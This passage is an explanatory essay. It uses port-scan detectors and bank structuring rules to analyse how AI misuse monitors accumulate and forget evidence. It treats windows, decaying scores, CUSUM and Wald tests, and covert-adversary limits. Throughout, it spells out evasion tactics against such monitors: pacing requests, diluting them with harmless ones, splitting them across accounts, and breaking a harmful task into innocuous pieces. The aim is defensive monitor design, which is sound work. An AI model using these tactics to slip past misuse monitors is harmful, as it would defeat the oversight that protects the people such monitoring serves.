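# What slow port scans and structured cash deposits teach about pacing attacks on AI misuse monitors

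## What port scans, cash reports and AI misuse monitors have in common

Network intrusion detectors, the cash-reporting rules for US banks and the monitors that AI companies run on the use of their models all deal with wrongdoing done in small steps. A step might be a failed connection to a computer, a cash deposit of a few thousand dollars or a question about laboratory chemistry. Honest people do these things millions of times, so the acts are suspicious only when added together. To add them up, a detector needs a record of earlier acts, but it can't keep every act at full weight forever. Storage fills up, customers object to long retention of their data, and a score that never fell would eventually reach the alarm level for anyone busy enough. Designers therefore have detectors delete old acts or give them less weight, and an offender who knows this can spread acts out so that the detector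 never has enough of them on record at once.

Port scanners and money launderers were pacing their activity to avoid detection more than twenty years ago. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) noted in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that attackers could defeat the simplest scan detectors just by slowing down. A year later, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) answered a bank's question about customers who spread their deposits over several days. AI companies have met the problem more recently. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, its September 2026 announcement of a monitoring product, Anthropic explains that it keeps data because the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough.

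### Port scans

Every computer on the internet has a numerical address, and each service it offers, such as a web or mail server, answers on a numbered port. A port scan tries to connect to many addresses or many ports to find computers or services that respond. Attackers scan to find vulnerable machines before they try to break in. Jung and colleagues report that at one site that blocked scanners automatically, attackers usually compromised a machine within hours when the blocking failed, compared with days or weeks when it worked.

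Most of a scanner's attempts fail because the scanner does not know which addresses have a machine behind them. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of two sites whose traffic Jung and colleagues examined, only about 4.4% of some 132,000 addresses were active, so someone trying addresses at random would fail more than 95% of the time. At the other site, a research institute with 512 addresses, 42% were active, so a random search would fail less often. An ordinary visitor follows a link or already knows the server's name, and so usually connects, which makes failed connections better evidence of scanning than connections in general.

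Individually, they are still weak evidence. *Scan Detection*, by Simon, Xiong and colleagues, describes file-sharing programs that look very much like scanners because they try to reconnect to old partners, many of which have gone offline. Some search engines do scan, to find web servers to index, and each site decides whether that counts as hostile.

### Cash reports

US banks file two kinds of report relevant to small deposits. One is the currency transaction report (CTR), which a bank must file when cash transactions by or for one person total more than $10,000 in a single business day. The bank must also identify the person who carries out the transactions. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet for people whose bank has asked them for identification, explains that handling large amounts of cash is legal and that the bank must file the report whatever the reason for the transaction.

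Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgement. Under the federal regulation published in the eCFR, the duty to file begins at $5,000 and applies where the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" certain kinds of illegality. One of these is structuring, the crime of splitting cash transactions to avoid a reporting requirement.

The two reports cover different periods. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), the reply to the bank's question, explains that a bank does not add up deposits from different business days for a CTR. Such deposits can still be structuring, however, and the bank's anti-money-laundering programme should be able to find them, which it cannot do from daily totals alone. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly by FinCEN and the federal bank regulators, confirms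 that deposits at or near $10,000 do not require a SAR unless something suggests an intent to evade reporting.

Banks and other institutions filed about 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in 2025, according to a letter from two members of Congress summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of CTRs. The Treasury is now considering higher reporting thresholds and rules that consider how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

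### AI misuse monitors

A misuse monitor reads the requests people send to an AI model, and the model's answers, to find people seeking harmful help. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a fairly typical one. The company runs a set of classifiers, themselves versions of its Claude model, over conversations as they happen, and each classifier looks for one type of violation.

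Responses to a flag vary considerably in severity. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's next answer, stop the answer, warn the account holder or close the account. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Safety checks*, describes delaying an answer while further checks run, returning an error, limiting access to a model, and blocking either one user or a whole organisation. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of an extra check does not necessarily mean the company has found a violation. Such checks can still "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including defensive security work, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published before releasing its Astra model.

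A monitor that judges each exchange alone can miss a harmful task that a user has broken into requests that each look harmless (decomposition). *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes how every turn can stay below the alarm level while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. A stateful monitor, which keeps information from earlier turns or conversations, is meant to catch such cases. In 2025, Anthropic was already summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries account by account, to find behaviour that looks "violative only in aggregate", such as automated influence operations. OpenAI improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations for Astra, and gave its monitors a wider view of users it rates as high-risk.

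Keeping that information also creates problems for customers. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with its model Claude Fable 5, and many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model on those terms. The product it announced in September 2026 lets them hold the data in their own cloud accounts while automated systems analyse "a rolling window of traffic".

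### Thresholds, windows and error rates

A detector's threshold is the count or score at which it raises an alarm or a report falls due. Its window is the period of time, or the number of recent events, that it covers. For a CTR, the threshold is $10,000 and the window is one business day. An early network detector, the Network Security Monitor, flagged any source that connected to more than 15 different addresses within a set time. An act counts in full while it is inside the window and not at all afterward. With decay, an accumulated score instead shrinks as time passes or further events arrive, so an old act still counts, but less and less.

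Limited memory alone can force a detector to use a short window. When Simon and colleagues tested a scan detector on traffic at the University of Minnesota in 2005, one gigabyte of memory held about four million records of network connections, or roughly 20 minutes of traffic. To label their training data reliably, they followed each source for three days, which they could do only because labeling did not have to happen in real time. Machines now have far more memory but also far more traffic to record.

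Simon and colleagues explain that lowering the threshold often fails as a remedy for slow offenders, because a threshold low enough to catch slow scanners can raise so many false alarms that the detector becomes useless. Moving the threshold changes both the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

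Researchers who want to compare detectors without fixing a threshold often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harmful cases are, so a detector with the same AUROC can produce a manageable number of alarms or far too many to review, depending on who uses the system.

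### Why most alarms are false

Rarity is the harder constraint. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 99% of harmful users and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million users there are 100 harmful ones, of whom the monitor flags 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless users. That makes about 100 false alarms for each true one, and the chance that a flagged user is harmful is

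(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. The figures come from a medical example that Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used in 2000 to introduce the same problem in computer security. People tend to overlook the base rate, meaning how common the condition is to begin with, and so they read "99% accurate" as "99% likely to be ill".

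Axelsson then worked through the example of a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If its detection rate fell to 70%, that share would drop only to 58%, but if its false-positive rate rose to one in 1,000, the share would drop to about 2%. So a defender in this position gains much more by flagging fewer harmless cases than by catching a few more harmful ones.

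Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all of them. He had no experiments from intrusion detection and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. Exactly how many false alarms an officer would tolerate is therefore a guess, but it seems safe to assume that too many would have this effect. Ignoring the alarms defeats the purpose of having a detector. However, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive because so few users are hackers.

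One solution is to add up evidence. Suppose the monitor in the example checks every user three times and its errors are independent, so that a harmless user has a 1% chance of a flag each time, whatever the earlier results. After two checks, about 98 harmful users and 100 harmless ones have two flags, so a user with two flags is about as likely to be harmful as harmless. After three checks, 97 harmful users and one harmless user have three flags, so three flags together are strong evidence even though a single flag is nearly worthless.

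Real errors are rarely that independent. A file-sharing program that can't find the peers it used to connect to fails repeatedly for the same innocent reason, and a toxicologist's tenth question may look as alarming as the first. Adding up evidence over time then produces repeated false evidence against the same people, and the gain is smaller than it would be if errors were independent.

The example also shows how an offender benefits when a detector drops old flags. If the first flag has left the record before the second arrives, the offender is again one of about ten thousand users with a single flag, nearly all of whom are harmless.

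### Three ways of keeping a total low

Pacing spreads suspicious acts over time, so that a detector never holds enough of them in memory at once to raise an alert. Dilution mixes the acts with harmless ones, so that they make up a smaller share of the record. Splitting among identities divides the acts between several addresses, depositors or accounts, so that none of them builds up a large total.

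Pacing, spreading activity across accounts, and mixing in harmless activity call for different defences. A longer memory helps against pacing but not against many accounts that each act once, and linking those accounts doesn't help if harmless activity can reset their score. Designers often address only part of the problem. Jung and colleagues treated each remote address as a separate identity and did not try to detect scans spread across several addresses. They also limited their aim to scans lasting up to several hours, because each of their traffic records covered a single day.

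Network defenders and bank regulators have had decades to try keeping longer records, gathering better evidence and linking identities, and bank regulators also have a law against the evasion itself. The lessons for AI companies depend on which of these countermeasures lasted and whether the conditions that made them work also hold for AI monitors. One such condition is being able to identify the person involved. A US bank must take identification from anyone who makes a reportable cash transaction, whether or not they hold an account. When OpenAI's model reaches a user through another company's application, OpenAI asks that company to keep blocked users from opening new accounts.

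## How detectors add up evidence and how they forget it

Detectors commonly use one of four designs to add up suspicious acts. Depending on the design, a detector loses evidence as time passes, as further events arrive, or when harmless behaviour offsets it.

### Counting within a window

The simplest detector counts suspicious acts over a fixed stretch of time:

N(t) = number of suspicious acts between t − W and t

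Here W is the length of the window. An act leaves the count only after time W has passed, no matter how many harmless acts follow it. If the designer instead defines the window as a number of events, such as the last thousand, each new event pushes out the oldest one. An act then stays in the count until enough new events arrive, however long that takes.

Many detectors reset their counts instead of sliding the window along continuously. In *Stochastic Analysis of Horizontal IP Scanning*, Leonard, Yao and colleagues modelled the rules of two popular intrusion detectors, Snort and Bro. The modelled Snort resets each source's count to zero at regular intervals, much as the count toward the $10,000 cash report restarts every business day, so acts on either side of a reset are never added together. The modelled Bro resets the count only after the source has gone a set time without trying a new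 address that fails to respond, so each new failure postpones the reset. With the same settings, the second rule catches every scanner that the first one catches, but it needs a separate timer for each source and longer lists of addresses.

Deleting old records saves memory. Leonard and colleagues add that unlimited histories give outdated information the same weight as new information, a problem that more storage would not solve.

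### A score that decays

A decaying score avoids the sudden loss of evidence at the edge of a window:

R(t) = λR(t − 1) + s(t)

Here s(t) is the suspicion score of the newest event, such as one turn of a conversation, and λ is the share of the old total that survives each step. Written out in full, the total is

R(t) = s(t) + λs(t − 1) + λ²s(t − 2) + …

so with λ below 1 the weight of an act shrinks by the same factor at every step.

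The exponentially weighted moving average, a close relative, is one of the standard methods that Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) survey in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. It multiplies each new score by 1 − λ, which turns the sum into an average. The sum and the average raise the same alarms if the designer rescales the threshold to match. Without that adjustment, a score may never raise an alarm, however often it repeats, because a weighted average of equal scores never exceeds that score, as *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves.

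An honest but heavy user, such as a nurse who often asks an AI model about drug doses, might average a score of 0.05 per turn. The weights 1 + λ + λ² + … add up to 1/(1 − λ), so the nurse's total levels off at around 0.05/(1 − λ), which is 0.5 with λ = 0.9 and 5 with λ = 0.99. With no decay (λ = 1), the total grows without limit and reaches about 50 after a thousand turns.

A threshold of 1 might suit the first setting, but with λ = 0.99 it would flag the nurse almost permanently. The designer then has to accept the false alarms or raise the threshold well above 5. A higher threshold lets a new user, who starts from zero, do more harm before reaching it.

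A longer memory does make chance variation matter less. Suppose scores vary independently from turn to turn with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an offender averages 0.10 where the nurse averages 0.05. With λ = 0.9, their totals level off at 1 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the threshold is 1, the offender is above it half the time, but so are between 1% and 2% of honest users like the nurse at any given moment, which is far too many when offenders are rare. With λ = 0.99, the totals level off at 10 and 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the gap between them grows from roughly two standard deviations to seven.

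The improvement depends on offenders and honest users having different long-run averages. It does nothing for a toxicologist whose honest questions also average 0.10.

### Decay by the clock and decay by the turn

The formula leaves open what a "step" is. If it is a turn, the old total shrinks each time the user sends something. If it is a unit of time, the total shrinks whether or not anything happens:

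new total = old total × e^(−Δ/τ) + new score

where Δ is the time since the last event and τ sets how slowly the total fades.

An attacker can lower a score that decays with elapsed time by waiting (pacing), and a score that decays with the number of turns by adding harmless turns (dilution). Neither tactic works on the other kind of score. Mishra and colleagues index their signals by turn and also measure how the model's refusal rate changes over a window of turns.

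The choice of decay also affects which honest users look suspicious. Under elapsed-time decay, a total settles at the average score multiplied by the number of requests per unit of time and by τ, so someone who sends ten times as many requests of the same kind has ten times the total. A company that passes thousands of customers' questions through a single account could look suspicious through volume alone. Under per-turn decay, the level depends only on the mix of requests, regardless of volume. A designer may well choose per-turn decay to be fair to heavy users, but it lets harmless requests reduce the total.

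Running both scores at once would cover each one's weakness, but it would also give honest users two ways to set off an alarm. Many of these methods began in factory quality control, where a similar combination was proposed in 1982. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, cite that proposal, which was to run a cumulative sum alongside a chart that judges each measurement by itself. They accept this combination but criticize the many newer methods that feed one chart's output into another, because they found that these added complexity without improving detection.

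### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) forgets by subtracting a baseline:

G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the evidence from the newest event, and k is a baseline set somewhat above what an ordinary event produces. Evidence above the baseline raises the total, and evidence below it lowers the total, though never below zero.

With k = 0.075, the nurse's total falls by 0.025 per turn on average, so it keeps returning to zero however long the nurse uses the service. The offender's total rises by 0.025 per turn on average and eventually crosses any threshold. A decaying score levels off even for offenders, possibly below the alarm level, so it can't guarantee detection. But the toxicologist's total rises as steadily as the offender's and will eventually cause a false alarm unless the designer gives such users their own baseline.

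The floor at zero prevents users from building up credit. Without it, a year of ordinary use would push the total far below zero, and later offences would have to make up the difference before they registered. A plain average of everything on record has the same fault. Knoth and colleagues report that charts of this kind are good at detecting a change that is present when monitoring starts but very poor at detecting later changes. They also endorse an older principle that an observation should never gain weight as it ages.

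Harmless acts can still earn limited credit by cancelling suspicion that has already built up. If the detector updates its total once per event, an attacker can therefore lower the total by mixing in harmless acts, but pausing has no effect. If it updates once an hour, pausing also lowers the total, because the detector subtracts the baseline even in quiet hours. In both cases, activity that averages less than the baseline has no lasting effect on the total.

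The statistical version of the method replaces x(t) − k with the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation after a change (here, misuse) divided by its probability under normal conditions. The logarithm is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. If the measurements follow a bell curve with the same spread before and after the change, this gives the formula above, apart from a scale factor, with k halfway between the two means. The value 0.075 is that midpoint.

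Xie and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated measurements that have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. The shift is invisible in a plot of the raw data, but a cumulative sum with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have produced a false alarm at observation 112. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI conversations, using the average for harmless conversations as its baseline.

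### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced a related test in the 1940s for deciding between two fixed hypotheses, for example that a source is a scanner or that it is an ordinary visitor. The running total is again a sum of log-likelihood ratios, this time with two boundaries:

L(n) = L(n − 1) + z(n), stopping when L(n) ≥ a or L(n) ≤ −b

z(n) is the log-likelihood ratio of the newest observation. The test ends with the source classed as an offender if the running total reaches the upper boundary, or as honest if it reaches the lower one. Between the two, the test continues with another observation. The designer sets the boundaries according to how many errors are acceptable. Setting the upper boundary, a, to the logarithm of 1,000 keeps the chance of wrongly accusing an honest source at or below one in 1,000, by an inequality of Wald's that Bartroff and Tartakovsky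 (2024) discuss in *Beyond boundaries*. Three observations that are each ten times as likely from an offender as from an honest source are then enough to reach it, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. An observation ten times as likely from an honest source cancels one of them.

Only honest-looking observations cancel this evidence, which doesn't fade with time or with the number of events. If enough of these observations arrive, the total reaches the lower boundary and the test ends by classifying the behavior as honest.

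Jung and colleagues based their scan detector, Threshold Random Walk, on Wald's test. The theory behind the test assumes that a source never changes kind, so it doesn't cover what a detector should do after an acquittal. But a source can change, as when a thief takes over an account or a customer turns to crime. If a detector never tests a source again, an early acquittal protects that source permanently. If it starts a new test from zero after each acquittal, it works much like a cumulative sum, which amounts to a series of Wald tests with the lower boundary at zero.

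Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof requires independent observations that all follow the same distribution.

### What the optimality results assume

A similar result holds for the cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 without proving that it was the best method available. In 1971 Gary Lorden defined the problem precisely as minimizing the worst-case average detection delay while keeping the average time between false alarms at or above some value γ. The worst case covers both when the change happens and what the detector observed beforehand. Lorden showed that no method beats the cumulative sum as γ becomes very large. Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is optimal for every γ, although Xie and colleagues note that this exact result applies to a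 slightly modified version.

For large γ, the shortest possible delay is roughly

delay ≈ log γ / D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that each observation provides once the change has happened. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed number of observations to the delay, about 2.3/D. When the mean shifts by three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is another of the examples in the survey, that comes to about eight observations. For the shift of 0.1 in the earlier example it is about 460. So a defender with strong evidence can cut false alarms cheaply, but a defender with weak evidence pays heavily in delay.

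The proof assumes that the designer knows how observations behave before and after the change, that the observations are independent, and that the change happens once and lasts. A further, usually unstated, assumption is that the change doesn't depend on the detector. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) points out that an opponent who understands the detector violates this assumption.

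Knowing what misuse will look like is probably the least realistic requirement, because the offender decides that. Xie and colleagues describe two partial remedies. In the first, the detector tries many possible kinds of change and uses whichever fits best. There is usually no simple way to update the resulting total, so engineers often restrict the search to recent observations, which brings back a window and its limits. In the second, the designer specifies a range of possible behaviours and tunes the detector to the one hardest to detect. This is provably optimal for some ranges, but the guarantee doesn't cover behaviour outside the range.

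An adaptive opponent can also offend briefly and then go back to normal, so that the change doesn't last. The survey treats such temporary changes as a separate problem, and changes that move around a network as another. When a change moves around, the network as a whole stays abnormal but no single computer does for long, so existing methods that keep a cumulative sum for each computer no longer apply. An offender who moves from account to account creates much the same difficulty.

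The observations are probably not independent either, since a person's next question often depends on the last answer. Later work extended the theory to dependent observations, provided that the average evidence per observation settles at some positive value, but an opponent who keeps changing behaviour can prevent that.

Some of the guarantee still holds. Lorden's criterion already covers the worst possible starting time, so an offender who waits for a good moment to begin gains no more delay than the theory allows for. The false-alarm rate depends only on the behavior of honest people, which an offender mostly can't control and the defender can measure. The guarantee of few false alarms is therefore safer than that of quick detection.

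### How much can stay hidden

Ramtin and colleagues consider an opponent who knows the required time between false alarms, γ, and who behaves more like an ordinary user as γ increases. Against this opponent, even the best detector's delay in catching an attack can grow in proportion to γ, rather than with the logarithm of γ as in the classical theory. A genuine alarm then takes about as long to arrive as a false one, so it is of little use.

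But activity that looks nearly normal also achieves less at each step. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) measures total damage as the strength of the activity multiplied by the time until detection. In the paper's model, the most damage an opponent can do before detection grows only as the square root of γ. This is a poor trade-off for the defender, because halving that maximum would mean accepting false alarms four times as often.

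An older result, the square-root law of covert communication, leads to a similar limit. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, analysed a sender who transmits by radio to a receiver while a warden tries to detect the transmission. Both the receiver and the warden hear the signal through random noise. If the warden is to do little better than guess, the amount of information the sender can get through grows only as the square root of n, the number of times the sender uses the channel. If the amount sent grows faster than that, either the warden almost certainly detects the transmission or the receiver can't read it reliably. A comparable law was already known in steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside images and other files.

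*Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2016) studies a case closer to counting suspicious acts. An honest sender's packets arrive at random times, and a second sender slips extra packets into the stream. The warden can observe when packets arrive but not what they contain. Again, the number of extra packets that can stay hidden grows only as the square root of the number of honest ones. If it grows faster, a warden who only counts packets will almost certainly notice, because the chance variation in a random count grows as the square root of its average, and the extra packets have to fit inside that variation. A hundred times as much honest traffic therefore hides only about ten times as many extra packets. The share of traffic that can be hidden shrinks as the record gets longer, so dilution gives diminishing returns against a defender who keeps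 the whole record.

Unlike real defenders, the wardens in these proofs keep every observation and know exactly how honest traffic behaves on average. Any detector with a window or decay discards some of that evidence, so more hidden activity can get past it than the theory predicts. Real traffic also rises and falls for reasons nobody has modelled, which makes hidden activity still harder to detect.

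The law has exceptions too. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) extends it to a broad class of channels, but only if the sender can't mix other signals to look like silence. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) notes that the law can fail for messages hidden in the timing of a queue. In an example from Soltani and colleagues, the second sender adds no packets and only delays existing ones, so that their timing still follows the honest pattern. The hidden information can then grow in direct proportion to the traffic.

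For a misuse monitor, the equivalent would be harmful requests that match honest ones in everything the monitor measures. Each would contribute no evidence (D would be zero), so a longer memory would not help, and the defender would have to measure something else. These laws also don't help much when there is little activity, because they describe how totals grow over long records, and an offender may need only a few answers.

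## Slow port scans and the detectors built to catch them

### Counting probes within a window

The earliest scan detectors raised an alarm when one source made N probes within M seconds. The Network Security Monitor introduced such a rule in 1990, and two widely used intrusion detectors, Snort and Bro, had their own versions, which Jung and colleagues described in 2004. Snort counted how many local addresses or ports a source had tried and, by default, raised an alarm at five addresses within 60 seconds. Bro counted only failed attempts for some common services, including web and mail, and every attempt for the rest. The two research sites that supplied the study's data had set Bro's threshold at 20 addresses.

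A rule like this catches only scans that exceed a certain speed, so serious attackers leave gaps between their probes, as Ring, Landes and Hotho explain in *Detection of slow port scans in flow-based network traffic* (2018).

Lowering N would catch slower scanners, but data from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory show that it had little room to do so without risking many extra alarms. Scanners worked at very different speeds, so the number of dead addresses that known attackers tried in a day varied enormously. To catch most of them by counting failures alone, the laboratory would have needed a threshold well below 20. That threshold would also have flagged some of the 116,386 other outside computers that contacted the laboratory that day, and flagging even 1% of them would have added more than a thousand alarms.

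Lengthening M causes similar trouble. Suppose the threshold is 20 failures and a proxy (a machine that passes on the requests of many users) makes one failed connection an hour. With a ten-minute window it never comes near the threshold, but with a 24-hour window it crosses it every day. In *Distributed Evasive Scan Techniques and Countermeasures*, Kang, Caballero and Song (2007) describe the extreme case, Bro's original rule, which never removed anything from a source's count and so would eventually flag anyone. Bro's developers later added ways to discard old records.

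Many of Snort's alarms were false even with its one-minute window. When Jung and colleagues ran it on a day of the Berkeley laboratory's traffic, 57 of the 148 outside computers it flagged were harmless. Snort counted successful connections as well as failed ones, so a search engine's crawler could set it off by fetching pages from several of the laboratory's web servers.

Administrators still have to choose between missing slow scans and getting more false alarms. Cisco's *Portscan Types, Protocols, and Filtered Sensitivity Levels*, which covers the older Snort 2 engine, describes three settings. The low setting uses the shortest time window and looks only at refusals from the targeted computers, which keeps false alarms down but may miss slow scans. The medium setting has a longer window and also counts connections, so busy machines such as proxies may trigger it. The high setting has a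 much longer window and can detect scans spread over time, but Cisco warns administrators to keep tuning it by listing addresses for the detector to ignore. The detector then raises no alarms for those addresses, even when a scan is real.

### Spice: keeping unusual packets longer

A detector that uses a time window keeps every event for the same length of time, however informative the event is. Spice, a detector that Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney described in full in 2002, uses more of its memory for the events most likely to matter. It works in three steps.

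It first scores how unusual each packet is, using the probabilities of different combinations of source, destination and port in the network's ordinary traffic. Packets for the main web server are common and score low, while a packet for an unused port on a machine that outsiders rarely contact scores high.

Spice then keeps each packet for a time proportional to its score. If the score is the negative logarithm of the packet's probability, a standard measure of surprise, a one-in-a-million packet scores twice as high as a one-in-a-thousand packet and stays in memory twice as long. Spice soon discards ordinary traffic, which makes up nearly all the volume, so it has room to hold suspicious packets for days or weeks.

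Finally, Spice groups the packets it has kept. It stores them as points in a graph, links related ones, and reports a scan when the links in a group are strong enough. There are too many possible groupings to check them all, so Spice uses simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and keeps mostly those that improve the result. Packets in a group can come from different source addresses.

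The grouping step matters because rarity alone is poor evidence of a scan. Jung and colleagues criticise another detector of the period, by Leckie and Kotagiri, which compared a source's targets with those of ordinary visitors. If most visitors go to a few popular servers, someone who connects to a colleague's desktop computer can look like a scanner. One such connection is less of a problem for Spice, which needs several related odd connections to identify a scan.

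Spice's long memory required a lot of computation. Jung and colleagues judged that Spice needed significant processing while running and was much more complex than the detector they proposed instead.

### Threshold Random Walk: weighing each attempt

That detector, Threshold Random Walk, was based on a pattern in the same traffic records. The proportion of failed attempts separated scanners from other visitors, which the number of failures had not done. Apart from the known attackers, nearly all outside computers either succeeded in every attempt or failed in every attempt. A counting rule treats a busy proxy with 20 failures among thousands of successes the same as a scanner with 20 failures and no successes, even though the proxy's failure rate is far lower.

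The detector runs Wald's test on each source. It multiplies likelihood ratios instead of adding their logarithms, so the running value starts at 1 rather than 0. It counts only the source's first attempt at each local address, so a mail program that keeps retrying one dead server adds just one failure.

The designer has to supply two success rates. The usual values, which Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) list in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, are 0.8 for harmless sources and 0.2 for scanners. The updates are then

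after a failure: ratio × (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.8) = ratio × 4

after a success: ratio × 0.2/0.8 = ratio ÷ 4

For a detection rate of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the upper boundary is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower one is 0.01/0.99 = 1/99. Three failures in a row bring the ratio only to 64, but a fourth brings it to 256, and the detector flags the source as a scanner.

Four failures spread over a month count as much as four within a second, provided that the detector still has the record.

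The actual error rate should be lower than the designer asked for, because each attempt changes the ratio by a factor of four, which carries it past the boundary. If a harmless source's attempts succeed independently 80% of the time, the chance that its ratio reaches 256 before 1/256 is 1 in 257, or about 0.4%. The 80% figure is cautious. Almost no harmless visitors in the data tried a dead address, but Jung and colleagues assumed a lower success rate to avoid flagging crawlers that follow outdated links and proxies that serve many people.

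The detector identifies scanners faster on emptier networks, where more of their connection attempts fail. Wald's approximate formula gives an average of 5.4 attempts to identify a scanner that succeeds 20% of the time, and 11.8 for one that succeeds 40% of the time.

### What the tests found

Jung and colleagues ran the three detectors on the same day of Berkeley traffic. They left out worms and traffic to certain blocked ports, which the laboratory's Bro system did not check for scans. The table shows how many sources each detector flagged, by kind.

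| Detector | Known scanners (121) | Probable scanners (692) | Harmless sources (2,811) | Average addresses tried before a known scanner was flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Random Walk | 121 | 659 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Bro | 121 | 0 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Snort | 63 | 28 | 57 | 16.8 |

Bro's perfect score in the first column means little, because the known scanners were the ones Bro had flagged at the site. The more interesting difference is in the second column, which covers lower-volume sources that Bro had not flagged. At the smaller site, Threshold Random Walk flagged 234 of 236 probable scanners and none of 96 harmless sources.

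These results need some caution, however, because the researchers had no independent list of probable scanners. They instead gave that label to any source that failed at more than 80% of the addresses it tried. Threshold Random Walk measures much the same thing, and they admit that their argument is "nearly circular". The label does have some support, since the probable scanners resembled the known attackers in how many dead addresses they tried.

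The false alarms are easier to assess because the researchers examined each one. Of the 30 harmless sources, 29 were crawlers or proxies and one was probably a mail sender with an outdated address list. Three other false alarms had disappeared once the detector stopped penalising outside computers for replying to connections from inside the laboratory.

Thirty out of 2,811 is a false-positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, most alarms would be false if offenders were rare. The rate was tolerable at Berkeley because scanners made up more than a fifth of the sources in this comparison, so about 96% of the alarms were true.

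The test also left out any source that tried fewer than four addresses, since the detector can't classify a source on less evidence. Berkeley had 54,921 probable scanners that day, and only 692 of them tried four addresses or more. Some of the others may have been slow scanners that a longer record would have exposed. The detector also missed a few web worms because they scanned slowly and had tried too few addresses by the end of the day.

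In practice, the record may be even shorter. Alsaleh and van Oorschot examined the Bro 1.4 version of the algorithm and found that each likelihood ratio, list of past attempts and verdict expires after a set period. This saves memory and lets the detector later retest sources it had classed as harmless. But it also makes timing matter again, so the claim that spacing makes no difference holds for the published algorithm but only partly for the software people installed.

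Threshold Random Walk found nearly 14,000 scanners at Berkeley in one day, counting the worms and other hostile traffic, while Bro found 122. The laboratory automatically blocked the scanners that Bro found, but its blocking system could not handle thousands of new addresses a day. Jung and colleagues therefore called for research into which scanners are worth blocking, since some may be slow or harmless enough to ignore. For proxies, they suggested requiring stronger evidence or lifting the block after a while.

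### False alarms on changing networks

Failed connections are reasonable evidence of scanning where the same servers run continuously at the same addresses. They are weaker evidence on a university or home network, where a laptop might share files in the morning and be asleep by the afternoon. People who connected to the laptop earlier will try again and fail, and the detector counts each failure as a sign of scanning.

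Alsaleh and van Oorschot tested the algorithm on traffic from two networks and found that between 19% and 50% of the sources it flagged were behaving harmlessly. The original evaluation of the same algorithm suggests fewer false alarms. False alarms increased with the number of services that came and went.

To solve this, the modified detector keeps a table of services that have recently answered a connection, in addition to its record of each source. It doesn't count a source's failure to reach a service in that table, because the source may well have had good reason to expect an answer. Failures at addresses and ports where nothing has been running still multiply the ratio by four.

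This removed 77% of the false alarms in one dataset but only 29% in the other. Entries in the table also need their own expiry time. If they stay too long, the detector misses scanners that probe services that closed long ago. If they expire too soon, a service that is temporarily offline causes false alarms again. The detector may also need a training period if the network's services are not yet known.

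Another weakness is that each successful connection lowers the ratio, so harmless successes can offset the evidence from failed connections. In *Limitations to Threshold Random Walk Scan Detection and Mitigating Enhancements*, Mell and Harang (2013) proposed three changes that require more computation and memory. They concluded that evading the improved detector would take several cooperating sources and much more effort.

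### Several windows at once

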